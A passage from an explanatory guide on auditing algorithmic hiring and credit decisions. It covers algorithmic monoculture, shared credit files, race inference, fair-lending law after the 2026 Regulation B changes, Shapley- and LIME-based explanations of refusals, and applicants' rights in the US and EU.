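The researchers also analysed an older experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere matched the independent baseline, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics comes from having a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists had made the fictitious applicants about equally attractive, so employers had few differences to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and recruiters deciding separately might still reject the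 same ones. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

### Running the models again

To find out whether these people would have done better by applying elsewhere, the researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run its models on all of them. An auditor could hardly run this test on human recruiters, but a pymetrics model always gives the same score for the same game results. The researchers obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person received a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

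People don't apply for 495 jobs, so the researchers also tried a more realistic search. For each person, they found everyone assessed by at least one of the same models, then drew at random from all the models that had assessed anyone in that group. This pool averaged 145 models. The share of people rejected by every model drawn first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These numbers are rough, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person.

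People who find a job usually stop applying, so those who reach ten applications in the observed figures may be unusually unsuccessful. The simulation also avoids this problem, because the number of applications in it doesn't depend on earlier results.

### Whether more variety would help

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is not in itself worse than variety. Its main point is that variety changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. A firm whose first choice has taken another job hires the next person on its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all.

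They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial group. That would be true if every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom. But if no algorithm were that biased, monoculture couldn't exclude a whole group, while a mixture of algorithms could do so by accident. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination.

They concede more on the quality of decisions, because a single algorithm that averages several algorithms' estimates did best in their hiring simulations. Using several independent algorithms came close behind. Together, these provide more information than a single algorithm that is as accurate as each of them, and they are more likely to identify good candidates whom everyone else overlooks. Firms may also be unwilling to share the data needed for averaging.

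Two theoretical papers also find that correlated decisions have advantages. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the welfare lost in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk doesn't seem grave. According to *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), outcomes are more efficient when decision-makers agree more closely, but inequality may grow if they agree more about one group than another.

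Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and co-author of the pymetrics study, objects that people who never reach a human reviewer have lost an opportunity. She argues that they could reasonably reject such a system if an easy alternative, such as some randomness in screening, would spread the exclusions more evenly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a human review is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job. The pymetrics data can't settle this because they record who was recommended, not who was hired.

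The argument about fixed numbers is convincing for jobs but weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to credit because, they argue, lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend. But a lender typically approves anyone who meets its threshold. If two lenders each approve 60% of 1,000 applicants, identical models serve 600 people and independent ones serve 840. The totals would match only if a shortage of money forced the lenders with independent models to raise their thresholds. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed thresholds would favour variety in hiring, but they consider such thresholds unrealistic for employers.

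More approvals aren't always good, however. Under independent models, a borrower who can't afford a loan also gets a second chance to obtain one.

### Shared credit files

Lenders with different models can refuse the same people if they rely on the same bureau files. These files may contain errors or too little information. A "thin" file has few accounts or a short history, which makes its score less certain. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that US credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less useful data rather than because the scoring models fit them badly. They estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approvals.

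Suppose two reliable borrowers both deserve a score of 700, and lenders require 660. If errors in the score are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the first borrower falls below the threshold 2.3% of the time. If the second has a thin credit file and the standard deviation is 40 points, that borrower falls below it 15.9% of the time. Three lenders would all refuse the second borrower only 0.4% of the time if they used scores with independent errors, but 15.9% of the time if they all bought the same score.

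Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing the same person. They can if the failure comes from random choices made during training, because a second run may turn out differently, but not if the data contain nobody like that person. If a creditworthy group makes up 1% of borrowers, a random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from it. Getting that risk below 1% takes 459 records. For people with little credit history, new information such as rent payments is therefore likely to help more than another model trained on the same data.

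### Infer race when lenders do not record it

US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about it for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. Auditors therefore often estimate it from a person's surname and address, a method known as Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race}).$$

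Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's area. The relative weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2/1.8, or 67%.

Wrong guesses about applicants' groups can hide discrimination. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.75. If 20% of the people whom the auditor assigns to each group really belong to the other, and these errors are unrelated to approval, the measured rates are 57% and 48%. The ratio rises to 0.84, and the lender appears to pass. Errors can also exaggerate a gap, for example if the method mostly misclassifies Black applicants in rich, largely white areas. An auditor should test the method on mortgage applicants who stated their race, though they may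 differ from car loan applicants.

### Search for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict default about equally well and still approve different people. An auditor with white-box access can train alternatives, for instance by leaving out some inputs, and compare their accuracy and impact ratios. Such a search was central to US fair-lending law, because the old federal rule let a lender keep a practice with a discriminatory effect only if it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means couldn't reasonably meet as well.

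The best-known public example is Upstart, an online lending platform whose model used information about applicants' education. In 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Using inferred race, the firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It also tested alternative models. By the final report in 2024, Upstart and the firm still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model. An auditor should therefore agree on a permitted loss of accuracy before starting to look for alternative models.

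Auditors can test the profitability of loans as well as approval rates. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compares the profitability of individual loans from a large US online platform. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. A higher profit on one group's loans suggests that the lender charges that group too much. The test doesn't cover applicants who never received a loan.

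### The missing evidence on lenders

The evidence on systemic rejection is much weaker for lenders than for employers. The Upstart monitorship and the profit test each concern one company. Shared files give good reason to expect lenders to refuse the same people, but no public study comparable to the pymetrics one has followed borrowers across lenders and counted those refused by all of them.

To settle the question, an auditor would need the following for a random sample of borrowers:

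- every application within, say, 60 days, with the lender, type of loan and amount
- each lender's decision, interest rate and main reason for refusal
- the bureau file, score and model version that the lender used
- later repayments on any loan or regular bill.

Credit bureaus hold some of the data needed to measure refusals across lenders. They record an inquiry when a lender checks an applicant's credit file, and an inquiry with no new account afterwards may indicate a refusal. But the borrower may instead have turned down an offer, so the auditor also needs the lenders' own records. The CFPB could request both sets of records from large firms and link them on a secure server.

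Borrowers who stop applying once they are approved can make independent lenders look like a monoculture. Suppose lenders decide independently, each refuses 40% of applicants, and borrowers stop after their first approval or third application. Everyone who makes three applications has already been refused twice, so 40% of them end up with three refusals. An auditor who compared that with the simple baseline of 0.4³ = 6.4% would wrongly infer a monoculture. Running all the lenders' models on the same people, as in the pymetrics simulation, avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, the auditor can check whether a second lender refuses people the first lender refused more often than it refuses other applicants with the same risk.

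Risk matters because lenders are supposed to agree about people who can't repay. Suppose two lenders each refuse 40% of applicants and both refuse 30%, well above the 16% expected from independent decisions. If 75% of applicants are low-risk and each lender refuses 25% of them, while the other 25% are high-risk and each refuses 85% of them, independent decisions within each group would produce

$$0.75 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25 \times 0.85^2 \approx 0.23.$$

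Half of the apparent excess disappears. Toups and colleagues prefer not to adjust for difficult cases because difficulty depends on who is judging. For credit, an auditor can partly address this by checking whether borrowers repaid. For people whom every lender refuses, the auditor would have to use rent or phone bills, or ask some lenders to approve a small random sample.

Once the data are linked, the auditor can also calculate an impact ratio for getting at least one loan.

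### Regulation B since July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in every kind of US credit. The CFPB implements it through Regulation B, which for almost 50 years recognised an "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. A new version of the regulation took effect on 21 July 2026. It states that the Act doesn't provide for the effects test, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains. A lender still breaks the rule if it chooses or applies a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, intending to favour or harm a group.

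An auditor can still calculate impact ratios and search for fairer models, but under the new rule a disparity by itself no longer supports a claim. If a lender's model relies heavily on postcode, for example, the auditor also needs evidence of why the lender included it. This makes internal emails and model-approval documents more important, and auditors need outside-the-box access to see them. Lenders also have less reason to look for fairer models themselves. Regulation B still requires them to keep records and notify refused applicants.

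The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban used to cover "acts or practices", which could include ad targeting, but now covers only statements and images. A paired-advertisement audit that finds that a credit offer reaches few Black users is therefore less useful under Regulation B than it was.

Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which gives the view of lawyers for the industry, welcomes the rule as clearer and says lenders can use advanced models with more confidence. But it also warns them that the risk of disparate-impact claims has partly moved to the states. The main remaining routes are:

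| Decision | Law that can still reach unintended disparities |
|---|---|
| Mortgages, refinancing and home equity loans | The federal Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Car loans, credit cards and personal loans | Some state laws, or the ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Hiring | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and some state laws |

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* points out that repeal would leave the Act's protection in place but could make it harder to enforce. New Jersey has adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover lending, and California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York also have strong laws. An auditor of a national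 car lender may therefore need to report results state by state.

Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such cases now. A 2025 executive order told them to stop using disparate impact, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Private plaintiffs and states can still sue under laws that allow it.

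The new rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, and two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), written for NCLC, which represents the two. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, and Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether they will accept the reading behind this rule.

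Even the old effects test didn't prohibit systemic rejection as such, because it applied to one lender's practices and to groups the law protects, such as those defined by race, sex or age. If five lenders refuse the same person because of the same thin credit file, and people with thin files don't disproportionately belong to a protected group, each lender may have acted lawfully under both rules.

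## Explain a decision that passed through several models

An auditor should settle who an explanation is for before choosing a method. A refused applicant needs grounds to act on, such as a wrong entry to dispute or a debt to pay down, which a count of refusals across lenders doesn't provide. An engineer wants to find a fault, such as a field that the software reads in the wrong unit. A regulator wants to know whether the same reason turns up in many refusals. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on credit models for FinRegLab, a US research non-profit, and found that no tool did best at every task.

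### One refusal explained in four ways

Suppose a lender's model estimates how likely a loan officer would be to approve each application, and software refuses anything below 0.6 without showing it to the officer. The estimates (invented) are:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Late payment | 0.6 | 0.1 |

An applicant with a late payment and a low income gets 0.1, which is 0.8 below someone with neither problem.

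LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Create variants of the case by changing some of its details.
2. Run the variants through the model.
3. Give more weight to the variants closest to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results and read off its coefficients.

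In the example, suppose a variant with one change gets a quarter of the original's weight and the variant with two changes gets a sixteenth. The fitted model then subtracts 0.54 for the late payment and 0.44 for the low income, a total of 0.98, which is more than the whole fall of 0.8. With equal weights, the figures would be 0.45 and 0.35. LIME's coefficients describe a slope near the applicant, so they needn't add up to the fall, and they depend on how the analyst defines "near".

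Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee built the popular method SHAP on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Start from a reference applicant, here one with a clean file and a high income. Switch the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, record each change in the estimate, and average over every possible order:

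| | Change due to late payment | Change due to low income |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment switched first | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 |
| Low income switched first | 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | −0.35 |

These always add up to the full difference from the reference, here −0.8. Twenty inputs can be switched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so SHAP software estimates the average from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

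The late payment alone lowers the estimate by 0.3, and the low income alone lowers it by 0.2. Together they lower it by a further 0.3, which the Shapley calculation splits equally between them. Nobody could work this out from the Shapley values of −0.45 and −0.35, because a model with no combined effect could produce the same values. Such a model would estimate 0.9 with neither factor, 0.45 with only a late payment, 0.55 with only a low income, and 0.1 with both.

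An interaction index reports the combined effect separately:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{late payment}) - f(\text{low income}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

For the first model this is 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.9 = −0.3, and for the second it is 0.1 − 0.45 − 0.55 + 0.9 = 0. The explanation of the first refusal then has three parts: −0.3 for the late payment, −0.2 for the low income and −0.3 for the combination. The list becomes unmanageable with many inputs, because 652 inputs form 212,226 pairs. An auditor would have to pick the pairs that matter most or that a credit expert suspects.

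A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have altered the decision. The usual procedure is to find the smallest change that gets the applicant over the threshold, excluding impossible ones such as becoming younger. Under the first model, the applicant would have passed without the late payment (an estimate of 0.7) or with a high income (0.6). Under the second, neither change would be enough, because the estimates would be 0.55 and 0.45. The two applicants therefore need different advice, even though their Shapley values are identical.

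### Reasons that leave out the best remedy

Dividing combined effects among inputs can leave the most useful fact out of a short list of reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares a refused applicant with an approved profile and gives the inputs with the largest Shapley values as the reasons for refusal.

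In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of a credit limit in use) add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3 units, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between credit history and utilisation, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If a credit bureau got that figure wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

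Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a lender applies a penalty when at least one of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither counts as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that works in every case. A sensible compromise is to give applicants the Shapley reasons along with any single correction that would have reversed the decision.

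Such corrections are hard to find in large models. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to suggest changes that would get 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year, ideally with no more than four changes each. For a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, the most successful tool got 98% approved but needed an average of 235 changes per applicant. The least successful suggested four changes and got 7% approved. On a simpler logistic model, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but 52% of its suggested changes were larger than any seen in a year of real data.

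Even a feasible suggestion describes how the model behaves and doesn't guarantee a result. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card with a personal loan improves one input and worsens another.

### Pass the blame back through the chain

A lender that explains only its own model may report that the applicant's credit score was too low, which the applicant can't do much with. The same problem arises in a recommender when a ranking model relies on another model's labels, as with Grok's labels at X.

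Calculating Shapley values for the whole chain normally requires access to every model in it, which competing or secretive firms won't give one another. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a method in which each firm explains its own model and passes the result back along the chain.

Suppose a bank compares a refused applicant with an approved one, and the estimated chance of approval is 0.5 lower. The bank attributes −0.1 of this to income and −0.4 to the credit score, which is 620 for the applicant and 720 for the reference. The bank sends the −0.4 to the credit bureau. The bureau explains the 100-point difference with its own model, then multiplies each part by −0.4 / −100 = 0.004:

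| Bureau input | Effect on score | Effect on chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment | −70 | −0.28 |
| High utilisation | −50 | −0.20 |
| Long credit history | +20 | +0.08 |
| Total | −100 | −0.40 |

The bureau returns the last column, and the bank can then explain its decision to the applicant in terms of the original records. Neither firm reveals its model, but both must use the same reference applicants, so the bureau needs to know who they are and have their files. If there are several, the firms repeat the calculation for each and average the results.

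If the bureau discloses only the score, the explanation stops at "−0.4 for credit score". If it explains the score in points but the firms don't link their calculations, the applicant learns that the late payment lowered the score by 70 points, but not whether that drop affected the bank's decision. The bureau may also have used a different reference from the bank's. If the bank has its own record of the late payment, the applicant sees two effects of one event, which somebody has to add together.

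Chen and colleagues tested the method on home-equity credit data, using simulated fraud and credit scores and a simulated bank model rather than those of a real bureau or bank. When they explained the bank model alone, the two scores looked like the most important inputs. Passing the attributions back to the scores' own inputs showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the person had fallen behind on payments. The method was also several orders of magnitude faster than the most accurate general-purpose methods.

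The method is also an approximation, because it treats every point of the score as equally important. If the bank approves everyone at 660 or above, the method assigns 70% of the blame to the late payment, 50% to the utilisation and −20% to the long history. An exact calculation with both models gives 83%, 33% and −17%. The method also assigns no effect to any bureau input if the applicant and the reference have the same score, even if a late payment and a long history cancelled each other out. Chen and colleagues suggest exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, where feasible. An auditor should therefore use the method to find out which firm's records to examine, then confirm the result by running corrected records through the real chain.

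### Comparison group and overlapping inputs

Every Shapley explanation depends on the reference group the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this effect in simulated credit data. They compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with only the narrow passers whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. This switch changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%.

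One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit. Risk here is in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment):

| | Broad sample of narrow passers | Most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
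| Contribution of credit card debt and limits | −0.07 | +1.14 |

Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Still, the applicant's record and the model were the same both times.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because an applicant wants to know where the application fell short of the actual standard. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine which of the two comparison groups to use here, because everyone in both had only narrowly passed. A lender should fix its rule in advance so that it can't pick the comparison that gives the least embarrassing reason.

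Overlapping inputs can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose late payments account for 30 points of a fall in someone's score, split evenly between separate fields for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and utilisation accounts for 15. Utilisation ranks first if each field is ranked separately, because each late-payment field accounts for only 10 points, but late payments rank first if their fields are combined. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat balance, limit and utilisation as one block, since any two of them determine the third.

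Software also has to decide what to put in place of a missing input. One approach takes a value from reference applicants regardless of the other inputs, which can create impossible people, such as someone with no debt and 90% credit utilisation. Another uses only values that fit the inputs already known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two agree in general only when the inputs are independent. Suppose a model uses income and ignores postcode, but everyone in one postcode has a low income and everyone elsewhere has a high one. The first approach attributes none of a refusal to postcode, while the second attributes half of it. The first suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs the lender's code uses. The second can help show that income carries information about where people live.

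### Tests on credit models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved such disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

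Explanation methods still disagree in recent credit studies. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, used a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs. But the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, which could be due to chance. A notice with room for four reasons could therefore list different ones depending on the method. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored both methods below its threshold for stability when they explained a neural network on two financial datasets.

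Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. Blattner and colleagues also tested the reasons against the models' own decisions. They used US credit bureau data and counted an applicant as refused if the predicted risk of default was above 10%. Each tool selected four reasons per refusal. They then looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four were really the main reasons, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. In a separate test, they improved the four inputs and counted how many refused applicants the model then approved.

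| Model and test | SHAP | LIME | Four random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants approved after improvement (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic model: lookalikes approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic model: applicants approved after improvement | 9% | 16% | 2% |

LIME was hardly better than chance on the complex models but did well on the logistic model, probably because its approximation is linear. The SHAP column covers tools that ranked inputs by how much they raised the risk. Some other SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so a strong point in the applicant's favour could be listed among the reasons for refusal. With one of these tools, the model approved 24% of lookalikes.

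Even among the better SHAP tools, two tools explaining the same complex model shared an average of only 1.8 of the four reasons. Grouping inputs by type of information raised this to 2.3. The tests favour SHAP over LIME for complex credit models, but they can't show that SHAP's reasons are the true ones, because nobody knows the true reasons in real data. The researchers also couldn't test the wording that applicants receive.

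That wording can introduce errors. Pratama and Tseng gave SHAP and LIME results to a small language model, Phi-2, to turn into a short explanation. In the case they audited, the explanation described three factors as raising the applicant's risk when the figures showed that they lowered it. Phi-2 is far weaker than current models, which would probably make this mistake less often. A lender that uses a language model this way should still check every sentence against the figures before sending the explanation.

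### Models that need no separate explanation

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read. In a points-based scorecard, each answer adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the lender uses the total to decide the application. Explaining the score requires no approximation, and no answer changes the effect of another unless the designers add a rule that makes it do so. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, because losing 20 points is a reason for refusal only relative to someone who didn't lose them.

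Simpler models are usually somewhat less accurate at telling defaulters from people who repay, measured here by AUROC. In Blattner and colleagues' tests, the logistic model had an AUROC of 0.820 and the gradient-boosted model 0.871. But the logistic model used 44 inputs and the gradient-boosted model used 652, so some of the gap may come from the extra data. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), a 2015 comparison of 41 methods found gains of 3 to 5 points from combining many models.

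Newer methods narrow the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses gradient boosting to produce a table of points that a person can add up by hand, and reports minimal loss of accuracy in many cases. Hybrid models keep a readable logistic formula and add a limited number of effects learned from decision trees.

A gain in AUROC can also make little difference at the threshold a lender uses. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models beat the best single model by 1.4 points, but it caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a random forest. Because a random forest is also a complex model, this comparison doesn't show how many defaults a scorecard would miss. A lender should count the extra missed defaults and wrongful refusals that a scorecard would produce at its own threshold before deciding that it needs the complex model.

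A readable model at the bank helps much less if its main input is an opaque score from a credit bureau. The whole decision is readable only if the bureau's score is readable too.

### Checks on an explanation

An auditor who receives an explanation can test it in eight ways. Most of them require at least the ability to query the model.

1. Ask for the settings: which output the method explains, the reference applicants, the treatment of missing inputs, any grouping and the number of samples. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist.
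2. Add up the Shapley values. If they don't equal the difference between the applicant and the reference, apart from sampling error, the explanation is incomplete or describes a different model.
3. Run the method again on the same applicant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs. Changing how the data represented age altered LIME's ranking less than simply rerunning it did, so its apparent robustness may have been noise.
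4. Change the reference group and see whether the main reason stays the same.
5. Group related inputs and rank them again.
6. Remove the stated reasons, then keep only those reasons and set everything else to the reference. In the opening example, removing the late payment raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.7, so it looks decisive. But with the late payment as the only problem, the estimate is 0.6, so it doesn't account for the refusal by itself. When the two tests disagree like this, the auditor should look for an interaction.
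7. Find real applicants who match on the stated reasons and check whether the lender refused them as well. Compare the result with randomly chosen reasons.
8. Compare the text that the applicant received with the direction and order of the figures.

The seventh check uses real applicants because LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial ones. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises unrealistic applications and discriminates only against real people.

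### Patterns beyond one applicant

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a decision even when the data the model used was wrong. A lender that refused someone credit because of one of Equifax's faulty scores could have correctly given the low score as the reason without revealing that the score was wrong.

One explanation also can't establish discrimination. Suppose 500 refusal letters all correctly give "short credit history" as the main reason. Without records of approved applicants as well, an auditor can't tell whether the lender approved other people with equally short histories, or whether the rule excludes one group far more often than another. The same problem arises across firms. A person with a thin credit file could receive accurate letters from five lenders without learning from any of them that the other four had relied on the same file.

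Explanations of a whole model can help locate a disparity but are less useful for removing it. Some tools that Blattner and colleagues tested identified inputs that accounted for much of the gap between groups, but dropping a few of those inputs made the models much less accurate and barely fairer. Automated searches that considered accuracy and fairness together found better alternatives.

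## Use the rights of the person affected

A refused applicant can demand information that an outside auditor would have to negotiate for. An auditor without access to a lender or a credit bureau can therefore make progress by helping applicants use their rights. The main steps are:

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Get the reasons | Ask the lender and the bureau for an explanation | The lender must give its main reasons or explain how to request them |
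| Get the file | Ask each firm for a copy of the personal data it holds, usually due within a month | Request a free report within 60 days from the bureau named in the notice |
| Correct errors | Ask the firm that holds the wrong entry to correct it | Dispute the entry, which the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate |
| Ask for human review | A right for many fully automated decisions and, under new rules, for consumer loans | No general right, though a lender may agree to reconsider |
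| Complain | Data protection authority, financial regulator or court | CFPB, state authorities or court |
| Join with others | A non-profit body can represent several people | Class action |

Applicants should copy the file before disputing it, because a correction may erase the evidence of what the lender saw. They should also get errors corrected before asking for a human review, since a reviewer who reads the same wrong entry will probably reach the same decision.

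### Two lists of reasons in the United States

A US lender that refuses an application must send an "adverse action" notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give specific and accurate principal reasons for its decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires anyone who relies on a credit report, including landlords, insurers and employers, to disclose any credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it (generally no more than four).

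The two lists cover different parts of the chain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains that a lender can't satisfy the first duty by listing the factors behind the score. Suppose a late payment lowered the score, but the lender refused mainly because the applicant had just changed jobs. Correcting the late payment would raise the score but might not change the decision.

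The 2023 circular also gave examples of inadequate reasons. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough. "Purchasing history" probably isn't either, if the lender cut a customer's credit because of the type of shop they used. A 2022 circular had already said that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

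The agency withdrew its interpretation, but the duty remains because it comes from the two statutes. Regulation B, as revised in 2026, also still requires notices. Much of the 2023 circular quoted that regulation and its official commentary, under which a lender must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection, so an applicant may receive a lawful notice and still not understand the refusal.

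### Whether disputes succeed

Disputing a credit file can work well when an entry is wrong. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with researchers' help. 262 found an error that might matter, 206 got at least one report changed, and 129 had a credit score change as a result. People without expert help would probably do worse. In a 2015 follow-up, 84 of 121 people with unresolved disputes still believed their reports contained errors.

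Complaining to a regulator has had mixed results. The CFPB reported in 2022 that the three largest credit bureaus had provided relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus blamed mass complaints from credit-repair companies, so the figure may understate the chances of someone with good documents. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes.

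Disputing entries in a credit file is much less useful if the error is in the calculation of the score. Every entry in Nydia Jenkins's file could have been correct, because Equifax's error arose when its software turned the file into a score. An applicant who suspects this kind of error should request the score and file again and compare them with the earlier copies. If the score has moved by 130 points and the file hasn't changed, the error is more likely to be in the calculation than in the data.

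### When a credit score is itself a decision

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

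These rights left a gap when one firm calculated a score and another used it. A German applicant known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The lender that refused the loan generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

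In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed most of this gap in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the firm that knows how the score works.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". An auditor with a lender's records could compare refusal rates on either side of a score. If the lender refuses 96 of 100 applicants just below 600 and 20 of 100 just above it, the score almost certainly decides the outcome. An applicant has only their own result, so they can't make this comparison.

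The ruling still doesn't cover some chains. Suppose a lender gives a bureau's score, a fraud score and an income check similar weight, and a loan officer genuinely considers all three before deciding. No single score dominates and the lender's decision isn't fully automated, so the GDPR's rights to contest an automated decision may not apply to the bureau or the lender. The applicant can still obtain the personal data each firm holds about them.

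### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. CK complained to the data protection authority, and an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain the logic of its assessment or to justify withholding it. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, another court didn't know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

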